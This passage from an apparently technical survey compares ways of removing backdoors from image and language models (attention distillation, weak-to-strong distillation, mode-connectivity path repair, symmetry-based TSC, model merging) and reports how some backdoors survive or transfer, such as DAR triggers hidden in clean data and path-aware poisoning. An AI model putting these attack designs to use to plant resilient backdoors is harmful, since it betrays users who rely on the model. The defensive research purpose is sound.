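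The student had to match a summary of the activations for the backdoor to be removed. When it matched the raw activations channel by channel, the BadNets attack still succeeded 98.4% of the time, compared with 3.8% when it matched attention maps in the same test. The researchers explain that clean images hardly activate the backdoor neurons, so a channel-by-channel comparison has little to correct in them.

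They tried four combinations of teacher and student:

| Teacher | Student | Effect on attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored network | Fine-tuned copy | Slight drop |
| Fine-tuned copy | Backdoored network (standard NAD) | Drop to 7.2% on average |
| Fine-tuned copy | Fine-tuned copy | Large drop |
| New network trained only on the clean set | Backdoored network | Drop of more than 80%, with a larger loss of clean accuracy |

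The new network cannot have the backdoor, because its training data contained no poisoned images, but it is a poor classifier. In a further test on BadNets, five such teachers of different sizes were only 61% to 65% accurate. Distilling from them still reduced attack success from 100% to between 3.0% and 4.7%, and the students kept 74.5% to 79.1% clean accuracy, compared with 81.2% under standard NAD. The success of such weak teachers suggests that much of the benefit comes from pulling the student away from its old internal patterns, much as FST and D3 push the weights away from their old values.

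A student that imitates the teacher too closely may also copy what is left of the teacher's backdoor. When Li and colleagues trained the student for 20 passes through the clean set, it overfitted to the teacher. They recommend stopping once clean accuracy no longer improves, after about five passes. Repeating the whole procedure five times did not help, and sometimes raised attack success by two percentage points.

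Small differences between NAD results mean little, because training runs can apparently differ by five points through chance alone. Neural Attention Distillation compared summing the channels with averaging them, which should make no difference because the normalisation cancels the division by C. Without squaring, however, summing left 6.9% attack success and averaging left 12.3%.

### Choosing β without the trigger

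A larger β lowers attack success, but it also makes the student match an imperfect teacher more closely. At β = 50,000, the student lost more than half of its clean accuracy. Li and colleagues set β separately for each of the six attacks in the main experiment. A defender without the trigger cannot tune β this way and may not reach the average attack success rate of 7.2%.

The paper proposes using only clean images to choose β, raising it until clean accuracy falls below an acceptable level. This is sensible if a larger β always weakens the backdoor, as it did in the paper's tests, because the largest value that keeps accuracy acceptable is then also the safest. However, the defender still cannot tell from this rule whether that value is large enough.

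### Tests on other networks

NAD did less well in a later comparison. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, repaired a PreAct-ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, again with 5% of the training data as the clean set:

| Attack | Success after NAD | After FT-SAM | After FST |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
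| Input-Aware | 0.9% | 1.1% | 0% |
| BadNets | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Trojan | 5.8% | 4.1% | 8.9% |
| Blended | 47.6% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| SSBA | 70.8% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| LF | 75.5% | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| **Average** | 29.0% | 4.4% | 2.4% |

Blended, SSBA and LF also survived plain fine-tuning in both studies compared earlier. This fits the concern in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* that NAD may not work where fine-tuning has failed to clean the teacher. Teacher quality does not fully explain the results, since NAD removed most of the LC backdoor in 2021 with a poor teacher. Zhu and colleagues used BackdoorBench's standard settings, which may work less well against an attack than a β chosen for it. Even where NAD had worked, small changes to the triggers reactivated most of the backdoors.

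Results for a single attack can also change with the set-up. Xu and colleagues found that NAD left BadNets with a success rate of 1.4% on BackdoorBench's PreAct-ResNet18 with 10% poisoning, but 48% with the same settings on their own ResNet-18 with 5% poisoning. Fine-tuning left success rates of 1.5% and 37% respectively, so NAD had no clear advantage in the first set-up and did worse in the second. NAD also tends to bring a CIFAR-10 model to a similar clean accuracy wherever it starts, which looks like a gain if the attacker's training left the model below that level and like a loss otherwise.

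### Later repairs by distillation

Several methods change what the student imitates. *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (2022) trains the student to match the teacher's attention maps and the relations between maps from different layers.

*Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) takes the suspect model itself as the teacher, without fine-tuning it first. The student learns only from the teacher's softened predictions on clean images, by minimising

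L = E[ D_KL(p_teacher ‖ p_student) ]

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Predictions on clean images should convey only the normal task. The defender needs no labels, and can even use images that belong to none of the model's classes. The student has to start from different weights, however, because an exact copy of the teacher would already have zero loss and would never change.

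Distillation from a clean teacher does not always remove a backdoor completely. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) tests distillation on a model that sorts images into groups without labels. The teacher trained on data with no poisoned samples. The student started from the attacked model and trained on clean images amounting to about 10% of the dataset. Distillation raised accuracy on triggered images from 73.3% to 85.8%, but the student still put some of them in the wrong group. The paper calls this mitigation rather than a complete solution.

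For language models, a clean teacher can be much smaller than its student. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, fine-tune BERT, a small language model, on clean data and use it to repair poisoned versions of LLaMA3, Vicuna and Qwen2.5. They train only a small set of added weights in the large model, which is much cheaper than changing all of them. The loss combines three terms:

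L = α · L_CE + β · L_KD + γ · L_FA

L_CE is the classification loss, L_KD compares the two models' output probabilities, and L_FA is the mean squared distance between their final internal features. BERT's features have fewer dimensions than the student's, so the researchers add a layer to BERT that converts them to the student's size.

On film reviews, with a rare string of letters as the trigger, attack success fell from 93–100% to 2–7%, and clean accuracy stayed around 96%. The method was less effective on models that sort news articles by topic. When the trigger was a particular sentence structure, attack success was still 46.8% for Vicuna and 37.6% for LLaMA3. Zhao and colleagues suggest that backdoors may be harder to remove from tasks with more classes.

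They also measured what each term contributes, this time with an inserted sentence as the trigger in film reviews:

| Terms in the loss | Attack success, LLaMA3 | Vicuna | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 99.9% | 90.2% | 83.1% |
| Labels and outputs | 84.3% | 91.2% | 68.5% |
| Labels and features | 5.4% | 5.8% | 32.6% |
| All three | 9.1% | 10.9% | 10.9% |

Most of the effect came from matching features, whereas matching raw activations failed in NAD. One possible reason is that NAD's teacher is a fine-tuned copy of the student and already has similar activations on clean images. BERT is an unrelated network, so the student has to change its features a lot to match it. The method assumes that the defender can download a clean BERT and has a clean training set for the task, which is more data than the few thousand images NAD needs.

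Two methods from 2026 use the poisoned model as its own teacher. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) freezes a copy of the model as the teacher and gives it inputs without the trigger. The student receives the same inputs with the trigger and is trained to reproduce the teacher's answers. A second term in the loss preserves the student's answers to clean inputs. *TMT* (2026) applies the same idea to models that control robots, using pairs of camera views with and without the trigger. Both methods train directly against the backdoor and need no clean model, but the defender must first recover the trigger or at least have triggered inputs. NAD's task is harder because it has neither the trigger nor triggered inputs.

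### Whether a new student inherits the backdoor

The student in NAD starts with the backdoor, so distillation has to remove it. A defender can also distil the suspect model into a new network, which starts without a backdoor. If clean images do not activate the backdoor, distilling on them will not transfer it to the new network, although training the old network on them would leave it intact.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They distilled a backdoored ResNet50 into a new, smaller ResNet18 using clean photographs:

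| Attack | Success on the teacher | Success on the student |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.1% | 0.1% |
| Blended | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| WaNet | 99.98% | 0.1% |
| Refool | 97.7% | 0.8% |
| DAR, using an image patch | 99.95% | 96.2% |
| DAR, using low frequencies | 100% | 96.7% |

The four standard backdoors disappeared almost completely, but this took 100 passes through the clean training data. A defender with that much clean data hardly needs the suspect model, since a ResNet18 reached 69.8% accuracy without any teacher and 70.5% with a clean one.

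DAR, the attack that Lee and colleagues propose, survives distillation because its trigger already occurs in clean images. The attacker finds a pattern that a few percent of the images share, such as a similar patch in one corner, and changes only the labels of those images. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds the pattern to another image. Some of the clean images that the defender uses for distillation also contain the pattern, and the teacher's outputs on them pass the backdoor on to the student.

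The researchers tested this explanation by changing the photographs used for distillation. DAR kept a success rate of 95% or more on a 50-class subset that included the target class, but the rate fell to zero without the target class. They also found that the channels behind DAR contribute much more to processing clean images than those behind the standard attacks. Relabelling so many images for the attack lowered the teacher's accuracy from 76.7% to 73.1% for the patch version and 74.6% for the frequency version.

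### What passes between language models

Experiments on language models had similar results. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) found that existing backdoors mostly do not transfer to students distilled on clean text, because the text rarely contains their triggers. A backdoor designed with the likely distillation data in mind did transfer.

Whether a student inherits a backdoor also depends on which of the teacher's outputs it learns from. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger, then distilled them on data without deliberately added triggers. Students that learned from the teacher's written answers refused 1.7% of triggered requests on average, about the same as before distillation. Students that learned from the teacher's probabilities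 for each next word refused 20.5% on average, and 85.5% in the worst case. These probabilities can reveal a slight tendency to refuse that never appears in the written answer.

These students rarely used the attacker's exact sentence. A test that searched for that sentence found a 0% attack success rate for every student, including the one that refused 85.5% of the time. A defender who checks a distilled model only for the teacher's exact output could wrongly conclude that the backdoor is gone.

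A student is much more likely to inherit a backdoor if the distillation data includes a few triggered prompts. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used 3,000 prompts and a short, rare string as the trigger. The backdoor did not transfer without triggered prompts, but students from all three model families acquired it when 150 prompts ended with the trigger. Llama and Gemma students acquired it even without a teacher, refusing 87% to 93% of the time after training on the attacker's prompts and responses alone. The smallest student, a Qwen model, refused 95% of the time after distillation but only about 10% without the teacher.

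In on-policy distillation, a newer method, the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies probabilities for each word. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, found that this method passes on backdoors more strongly than three conventional ones. When 2% of the prompts contained triggers, the attack success rate in the student was 89.2%, compared with 53% to 62% for the conventional methods. The backdoor still passed to the student when the researchers discarded every harmful answer it wrote. The backdoor largely disappeared when they averaged the teacher's predictions for triggered and clean versions of the same prompt, which suggests that the difference between these predictions carries it. The researchers propose a training method that suppresses such differences.

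A student can acquire a backdoor from poisoned images even when its teacher is clean, so a defender who repairs a model by distillation has to trust the images as well as the teacher. Ma (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, altered images so that a clean teacher would assign them to the target class, and added a trigger. The student learned from the teacher's answers to associate the trigger with that class.

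## Repair along a low-loss path between two models

Mode connectivity repair also uses a second network. It joins the two networks by a curve through weight space and takes the repaired model from a point on the curve, rather than using the second network as a teacher. Both networks may contain the same backdoor.

### Mode connectivity

A network's weights can be treated as one point in a space with one dimension per weight. Two networks trained separately on the same data usually end up at distant points, both with low loss. Networks on the straight line between these points tend to perform badly, but the points can often be joined by a curve along which the loss stays low. This is called mode connectivity, where a mode is a low-loss solution. *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (2018) reports that, for a fully connected network, the training loss was 0.018 at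 the ends and rose to 0.657 on the straight line, but never exceeded 0.024 on the curve.

The straight line fails partly because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. For example, a network with two neurons can compute max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which always equals x. Swapping the neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, gives a second network that computes the same function. Halfway between the two networks, every weight is the average of 1 and −1, which is 0, so the network outputs 0 for every input.

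The curve is usually a quadratic Bezier curve:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two networks, t runs from 0 at the first to 1 at the second, and θ is a third set of weights that bends the curve away from the straight line between them. At t = 0.1, the model's weights are 0.81w₁ + 0.18θ + 0.01w₂, so almost nothing comes directly from the second network.

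Training looks for the θ that minimises the clean loss averaged over the whole curve:

L(θ) = E[ ℓ(φ(t)) ], with t drawn evenly between 0 and 1

Here ℓ is the loss of the network at position t. The procedure repeats three steps:

1. Pick a random t and calculate the weights φ(t).
2. Run a batch of clean images through that network and calculate the gradient of the loss.
3. Multiply the gradient by 2t(1 − t), the share of θ in the network, and use the result to update θ.

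Training does not change the two models at the ends of the curve, so if both contain a backdoor, they keep it. The defender hopes that the networks between them do not have it, because the clean images train every network on the curve to do the normal task without training it to keep the backdoor.

### The original experiments

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) turned low-loss paths between models into a repair method in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*. In their main experiments, the defender has two backdoored models trained separately on the same poisoned data, in which the attacker had stamped a white block on 10% of the images. On CIFAR-10, the two VGG models were 85% and 87% accurate, and the attack succeeded at least 98% of the time. The researchers trained the curve between the two models for 100 passes over clean images from the test set,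 then measured the results on 5,000 other test images.

They tested two network designs on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed digits. Each result below lists clean accuracy, then attack success.

| Collection and network | Clean images | Path repair | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 2,500 | 88% / 1.1% | 84% / 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 50 | 63% / 2.5% | 46% / 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 2,500 | 87% / 0.6% | 85% / 0.7% |
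| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 250 | 77% / 2.3% | 83% / 20% |
| SVHN, ResNet | 250 | 89% / 4.3% | 89% / 63% |
| SVHN, ResNet | 50 | 82% / 16% | 76% / 60% |
| SVHN, VGG | 250 | 87% / 9% | 89% / 30% |

The path's advantage over fine-tuning depends on the model and dataset. With VGG on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning removed the backdoor about as well, and the path's advantage was almost entirely higher accuracy. On SVHN, its advantage was mostly a lower attack success rate. With ResNet on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning was more accurate when using 1,000 images or fewer, but it left far more of the backdoor.

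Training a new VGG on the 2,500 CIFAR-10 images gave only 50% accuracy, so the path preserves much of what the suspect models had learned. The method also worked when the attacker had poisoned 30% of the data for one model and 10% for the other. Networks away from the ends of the path generally classified triggered images about as accurately as clean ones.

Many defenders have only one suspect model. Zhao and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a copy of it and connecting the two with a low-loss path. In their test, they fine-tuned the copy on 2,000 images and trained the path on as few as 250. At t = 0.25 on this path, the attack failed completely. But the attack also failed on the fine-tuned copy, which was more accurate than the model at t = 0.25, so the defender could have kept the copy instead.

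### The path or the clean data

Fine-tuning and path repair use the same clean images, so comparing them is the most direct way to tell what the path adds. For VGG on CIFAR-10, the clean images alone account for nearly all of the drop in attack success. On SVHN they do not, but the rest of the drop could come from the second trained network, which only path repair uses, rather than from the path itself.

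The comparison also depends on how the defender fine-tunes. Zhao and colleagues varied the learning rate on CIFAR-10 and found the usual trade-off between lowering attack success and keeping accuracy. With 2,500 images, the path gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning at any setting they tried. With 1,000 images, fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01 gave higher accuracy than the path but left attack success at about 40%.

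The researchers offer two further analyses to explain why the path works. In the first, they made 1,000 copies of a backdoored model and added random noise to the weights of each. The typical size of the noise for each weight was the difference between the two end models. On CIFAR-10 with VGG, the copies averaged 21% to 24% accuracy, but the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time, so random changes damaged the normal task far more than the backdoor.

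This rules out the idea that any large change to the weights will do. It is weaker evidence for the path itself, because the noise moved the model about as far as the whole distance between the ends. The Bezier formula can be rewritten as

φ(t) = w₁ + t(w₂ − w₁) + 2t(1 − t)[θ − (w₁ + w₂)/2]

so at t = 0.1 the model has covered a tenth of that distance, plus whatever the bend in the last term contributes. A fairer test would have used noise of the same length as the repair. The noise also made no use of clean images, so the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of the curve.

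The second analysis uses input gradients, which measure how the loss would change if each pixel of an image changed slightly. For each image, the researchers compared the input gradient of a model on the path with that of an end model:

m = |s − 1| / 2

Here s is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The value of m is 0 if they point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles, and 1 if they are opposite. On the path, the gradients stayed closer to those of the end models for clean images than for triggered ones. The repaired models therefore process clean images much like the originals but process triggered images differently.

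This pattern describes a successful repair more than it explains it. A model repaired by fine-tuning might well show the same pattern, but the analysis compares models along the path only with the two models at its ends.

### Choosing a point without the trigger

The results in the table come from position t = 0.1 for VGG on CIFAR-10, 0.2 for both ResNets, and 0.7 for VGG on SVHN. A defender has to choose the position by clean accuracy alone.

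Accuracy is usually lowest near the middle of the path (t = 0.5), and the backdoor is strongest near the ends. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend moving away from an end until accuracy has dropped by a set amount. They suggest six percentage points if the defender can measure accuracy on a full test set. A defender with only the clean set can split it into five parts and test on each part in turn after training the path on the other four. These estimates are less stable, so Zhao and colleagues allow a drop of ten points in this case.

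This rule fits poorly with the results for very small clean sets. With 50 images, the CIFAR-10 model at t = 0.1 was 63% accurate, 22 points below the end model. A defender who accepted a loss of ten points would have to stop closer to the end, where the backdoor may still work. With 2,500 images, the model at t = 0.1 had lost no accuracy, so a defender following the rule would move further along the path than necessary.

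### An attacker who poisons the whole path

An attacker who expects this repair can try to backdoor every model on the path. Zhao and colleagues tested such an attack on CIFAR-10. The attacker trains two backdoored models, joins them with a curve by training θ and the two ends together on poisoned data, and releases only the two ends. The attack worked more than 95% of the time everywhere on the attacker's curve.

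The defender has to train a new curve, and training on clean data produced a different one. With 2,500 clean images, the model at t = 0.27 had 90% accuracy and 3.8% attack success. With 50 images, accuracy was 75% and attack success was 5.6%. Plain fine-tuning lowered attack success about as far, to 4.1% and 5.9% respectively, so the attack was not especially resistant to repair in general.

It did make t harder to choose. Against the ordinary attack, most models between t = 0.1 and 0.9 were safe, but here the safe range shrank to roughly 0.25 to 0.75. A defender who chose t = 0.1 based on the earlier experiments could end up with a model that still has its backdoor.

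### Blended triggers and endpoints that are too similar

All these experiments used a small white block as the trigger. Path repair did much worse in later tests with other triggers. When Li and colleagues compared results across six attacks, it was less effective than plain fine-tuning against the Blended attack. They suspect that triggers made of complicated noise interfere with training the path. Such interference could come only from the weights of the two endpoint models, because the clean images used to train the path contain no trigger.

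Their set-up suggests another reason. They used the same backdoored model at both ends. If w₁ and w₂ are both w, the formula shrinks to

φ(t) = w + 2t(1 − t)(θ − w)

which is a straight line from w towards θ and back again. At t = 0.3, the position they used, the model is 42% of the way to θ. This is really an unusual form of fine-tuning. It nevertheless worked better than ordinary fine-tuning against BadNets, so a simple backdoor can disappear without a second network.

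Replacing the model at one end of the path with a fine-tuned copy raised attack success for all six attacks. The average rose from 25.6% to 31.8%, and the figure for Blended rose from 64.3% to 70.7%. With more clean data, equal to 20% of the training set, path repair removed almost all the backdoors.

In *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) found an even larger gap between attacks. They joined a backdoored network to a slightly fine-tuned copy, trained the path on 5% of the training data and used the model at t = 0.4. On CIFAR-10, BadNets still succeeded 2% to 18% of the time, depending on the poisoning rate, while Blended succeeded 93% to 99% of the time. Their version of fine-pruning removed only 1% of the neurons before fine-tuning, so it was close to plain fine-tuning. With 5% poisoning, it left Blended with a 49% success rate, half the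 rate after path repair. On ImageNet100, a 100-class selection of larger photographs, path repair failed even against BadNets.

Peng and colleagues attribute this to the endpoints. Slight fine-tuning leaves the copy in the same loss basin, the region of low loss around the original, where the backdoor loss is also low throughout. A curve between the two models can therefore stay inside the basin. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) give a related reason to distrust fine-tuned copies. They found that plain fine-tuning can leave a network relying on the same misleading cues as before, and a trigger is such a cue. Researchers also use straight lines between models to check whether a repair has moved the model away from the backdoor.

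These failures mostly concern a defender with a single suspect model, and they do not show that a path between two separately trained models would fail against Blended. Path repair can still fail with a second independent model, however. *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking* (2022) tested it on a network that tracks an object through a video, using a second backdoored tracker trained from a different random start and taking the model at t = 0.5. With 5% or 10% clean data, precision was 82% to 84% on ordinary videos but only 17% to 22% on videos with the trigger.

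### Reordering neurons to separate the ends

Peng and colleagues get a distant second endpoint from a single model by reordering its neurons, which moves it elsewhere in weight space without changing any of its answers, as in the two-neuron example. The reordered copy still has the backdoor, but a curve between it and the original has to pass through weights far from both, and that part of the curve is trained only on clean images.

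Their method, Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC), works as follows:

1. Copy the suspect model and reorder the neurons in each layer so that the copy's activations on clean images differ as much as possible from the original's, position by position.
2. Train a Bezier curve between the original and the copy on clean images, and take the model at t = 0.4.
3. Reorder that model's neurons to match the original as closely as possible.
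4. Train a second curve between the original and the realigned model, and again take the point at t = 0.4.
5. Fine-tune the result briefly and use it as the starting model for the next round. The standard setting is three rounds.

The first curve weakens the backdoor but also lowers accuracy on the normal task. The second starts from the resulting model and restores accuracy by moving back towards the original basin.

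The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, separating the ends raises an upper limit on the average loss along the curve. A higher limit allows the backdoor loss to rise without guaranteeing that it will, and it applies to clean images too. The stronger evidence comes from experiments. These are attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning:

| Attack | No repair | Path repair | FT-SAM | TSC |
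|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 88.7% | 7.6% | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Blended | 99.6% | 99.0% | 29.6% | 10.5% |
| SSBA | 94.9% | 92.1% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| LF | 98.0% | 97.3% | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| WaNet | 85.5% | 20.8% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Input-Aware | 90.2% | 95.5% | 2.9% | 5.1% |
| **Average attack success** | 92.8% | 68.7% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| **Average clean accuracy** | 92.7% | 92.9% | 93.0% | 89.7% |

TSC removed far more of the backdoors than ordinary path repair, but it lowered accuracy by three points, while path repair and FT-SAM did not lower it. FT-SAM did nearly as well as TSC or slightly better against most of these attacks, so TSC's advantage over it is mainly against Blended. The advantage is larger against attacks designed to survive fine-tuning. For example, a modified BadNets attack still succeeded 60% of the time after FT-SAM, compared with 1.1% after TSC.

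The paper counts a repair as successful if attack success falls below 15%, a generous threshold. With 1% poisoning, Blended still succeeded 12.5% of the time after TSC, which counts as a successful repair. Accuracy can also fall more on harder tasks. On ImageNet100 with 0.5% poisoning, TSC reduced Blended's success rate from 94.3% to 12.6%, but accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6%. Three rounds of TSC involve six curves of 200 passes each, or 1,200 passes through the clean set, before the brief fine-tuning.

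Path methods do not need labelled images, because the path can be trained with whatever loss the original training used. Peng and colleagues repaired a backdoored version of CLIP, a model that learns from pairs of pictures and captions, using about 120,000 captioned photographs. Ordinary path repair left attack success above 96% in every test, while TSC reduced it to 5.3% or less. When the repaired model classified images without further training, its accuracy fell from 70% to 42% on CIFAR-10 but rose from 71% to 75% on Pascal VOC 2007. The researchers suggest that this difference arose because the photographs used for repair were more like the images in Pascal VOC 2007 than those in CIFAR-10.

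The TSC paper also tests an attack much like the path-aware one from 2020. The attacker reorders a copy of the backdoored model, trains a curve between the two models and its endpoints on poisoned data, and releases one of the endpoints. After TSC, eight attacks modified in this way succeeded between 1.6% and 7.3% of the time on CIFAR-10. This may be because many different reorderings separate the endpoints about equally well, so the attacker cannot be sure which one the defender will use. Training on clean data may also move the defender's curve away from the region the attacker prepared.

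### Paths for removing known training data

Recent work also uses these curves for machine unlearning, the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model. *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning* (2025) trains a curved path whose points are candidate models, then searches it for the best model and for the stretch where unlearning works. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) studies paths along which a model loses what it learned from one set of examples and keeps the rest.

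The search is easier in unlearning because whoever does it has the examples to be forgotten and can test each candidate on them. A defender removing a backdoor would need triggered images to run the same test, but doesn't have them.

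## Averaging a suspect model with others

Path repair has to train a curve because the networks on a straight line between two separately trained models usually perform badly. Models fine-tuned from the same base model have much less of this problem because their neurons are still in matching positions, and a plain average of their weights often works about as well as the originals. Engineers call this model merging and mostly use it to improve a model or combine several skills in one. It needs no training, and the simplest version needs no data.

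All the models must have the same architecture. If the suspect model has weights Wₚ and the defender has n − 1 others, the average is

W′ = (Wₚ + W₁ + … + Wₙ₋₁) / n

The same average can be written as the base model's weights W₀ plus a share of each model's change from them:

W′ = W₀ + Σᵢ λᵢ(Wᵢ − W₀), with every λᵢ = 1/n

The sum includes the suspect model. Some merging methods choose other values of λ or keep only part of each change.

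### The dilution argument

Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, proposed merging as a repair for language models. They reasoned that a backdoor found in only one of the merged models becomes a minority and loses its influence. The argument has three premises:

1. The models do the same task.
2. They do not share the backdoor.
3. Averaging keeps what the models have in common and weakens what only one of them has.

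The other models may also have backdoors, as long as the backdoors are different. This matters because a defender who knew that one of the models was clean could use that one instead.

Suppose A and B are linear models and only A has the backdoor. A model's margin is the score of the attacker's target class minus the score of the correct class, so the model outputs the target class when its margin is positive.

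| | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin on a clean input | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Added by the trigger | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Margin on a triggered input | +2 | −4 | −1 |

The trigger fools A but not the average. If the trigger adds s to the margin in m of n models, the average has a margin of −4 + sm/n. If s is 10 and only A is backdoored, the average of the two models has a margin of +1, so the trigger fools it too. If two of four models share the original backdoor, the average has a margin of −1, the same as when one of two models has it, so adding the extra models doesn't help.

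Real networks are not linear. Even without non-linear functions, the output of a two-layer network depends on the product of its weights, W₂W₁. If the attacker changed these by ΔW₂ and ΔW₁, averaging the backdoored model with the base gives

(W₂ + ½ΔW₂)(W₁ + ½ΔW₁) = W₂W₁ + ½(W₂ΔW₁ + ΔW₂W₁) + ¼ΔW₂ΔW₁

Averaging halves the middle term, as in the example, but quarters the last term, which comes from changes in the two layers acting together. *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (Li, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured such products in the attention layers of RoBERTa-large, a language model. The last term was less than 4% of the size of the middle one, so it has little effect there.

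The non-linear functions between layers are harder to account for. If a neuron's input is above zero only because of the trigger, halving the trigger's contribution can leave the input below zero, and the neuron then has no effect. A merged model's answer may also fall outside the range of its sources' answers. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) shows a triggered image that ends up in the target class when the attacker's change has a weight of 0 or 1, but not when it has a weight of 0.3. A defender therefore cannot use the linear example to work out how many models are enough.

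### Results on text classifiers

Arora and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to tell positive from negative film reviews, with 20% of the training data poisoned. They used five attacks. BadNet inserts rare strings such as "cf", and InsertSent inserts a whole sentence. Syntactic rewrites the text with an unusual sentence structure, LWS replaces words with synonyms, and BITE works in words that it has linked to the target label. These are the attack success rates:

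| Attack | No repair | Merged with one clean model | All five backdoored models merged | All five and the clean model | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100% | 59.3% | 17.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| InsertSent | 100% | 34.7% | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Syntactic | 95.7% | 38.5% | 20.6% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| LWS | 97.9% | 66.1% | 37.2% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
| BITE | 81.5% | 58.0% | 48.6% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

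Merging five backdoored models worked better than merging one of them with a clean model, which is good evidence for the dilution argument. The last column is a practical lower limit, since even a clean model gives some of the altered reviews the target label because rewriting a review can make it harder to classify. BITE's 47.5% is only six points worse than the clean model's rate. The six-model average was 92.9% accurate on clean reviews, slightly better than any of the backdoored models.

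On three other datasets, merging six models left average attack success rates of 2.8%, 26.5% and 50.5%, compared with 2.1%, 15.4% and 42.4% for a clean model. Results on film reviews were similar for larger models, including Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, which the researchers fine-tuned with low-rank adapters (small sets of added weights). When they merged a clean language model with one trained to produce harmful strings, attack success fell from 98.5% to 2%, but the merged model did worse than the clean model on four general tests.

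The other models need not have been trained on the same data as the suspect model. The researchers merged the backdoored film-review model with clean models trained on reviews from IMDB, Yelp and Amazon. When they merged it with the IMDB model alone, the BadNet attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time. With all three, it succeeded 13.1% of the time, and clean accuracy was 91.1%, about a percentage point lower than before. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* therefore goes too far in ruling out merging for lack of clean data or a clean model trained on the same data.

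The objection in that 2025 paper is stronger for unusual tasks, because the other models must still have the same architecture and the same set of possible answers as the suspect model.

An earlier method, *Fine-mixing* (2022), resets a share of the suspect model's weights to their values in the base model, then fine-tunes the result on a small clean set. Resetting more weights removes more of the backdoor, but it also lowers clean accuracy because the base model has not learned the task. The method needs fine-tuning to recover that accuracy.

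### Too few models and shared backdoors

Averaging two models often fails to remove a backdoor. When Li and colleagues averaged a RoBERTa-large model containing a BadNet backdoor with a clean one, the attack still succeeded 39.3% of the time on film reviews and 65.4% on news topics. Averaging three film-review models with different backdoors left average attack success rates of 9% to 21%. Li and colleagues write that defences of this kind typically need three to six models.

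Averaging just two models was enough in some of their image tests. On CIFAR-10, averaging a ResNet-18 containing a BadNets backdoor with one containing a WaNet backdoor cut the success rates of both attacks to about 10–11%. However, when they averaged two vision transformers, one with BadNets and one with PhysicalBA, which uses an object as the trigger, both attacks still succeeded 39.5% of the time. The two rates also stayed almost equal under three other merging methods, so the models may have learned overlapping backdoors.

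The researchers tested shared backdoors by merging four film-review models, two backdoored with BadNet and two with InsertSent. BadNet succeeded 56.3% of the time and InsertSent 7.4%, the same rates as when the researchers averaged one model of each kind. The formula predicts this if the models in each pair are nearly the same, since (2A + 2B)/4 = (A + B)/2. A defender who downloads several models trained on the same poisoned dataset could face this problem even if no attacker planned it.

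Li and colleagues propose swapping parts of the models instead of averaging them. Their module-switching defence takes each weight matrix whole from one model or another, so that a backdoor that runs through several matrices loses some of them. It has three steps:

1. Search for an arrangement in which connected matrices come from different models as often as possible. This takes 2.6 hours for two models, but the defender can reuse the arrangement for any models of the same design.
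2. Build the possible versions, for example by exchanging the roles of models A and B.
3. Use 20 to 50 clean examples per class to estimate which class an attacker might be targeting, and keep the version whose internal features are furthest from that class.

The third step, choosing which swapped version to keep, is essential. For a two-layer linear network, the two possible swaps together contain as much of the backdoors as the two original models, so one swap can be safer only if the other is worse. Across six pairs of backdoored film-review models, attacks succeeded on average 32.4% of the time against the selected versions, 41.9% against the rejected ones and 40.2% against plain averages.

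With one clean model and one BadNet model, switching reduced attack success on film reviews to 12.2%, compared with 39.3% for averaging. It helped less on news topics, where BadNet still succeeded 46.4% of the time, and it did worse than averaging against an attack based on sentence structure (48.0% compared with 36.4%). Its success also depends heavily on the arrangement used. An arrangement from a search that stopped early left BadNet's success rate on film reviews at 39.4%, no better than averaging.

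### A suspect model that has changed more than the others

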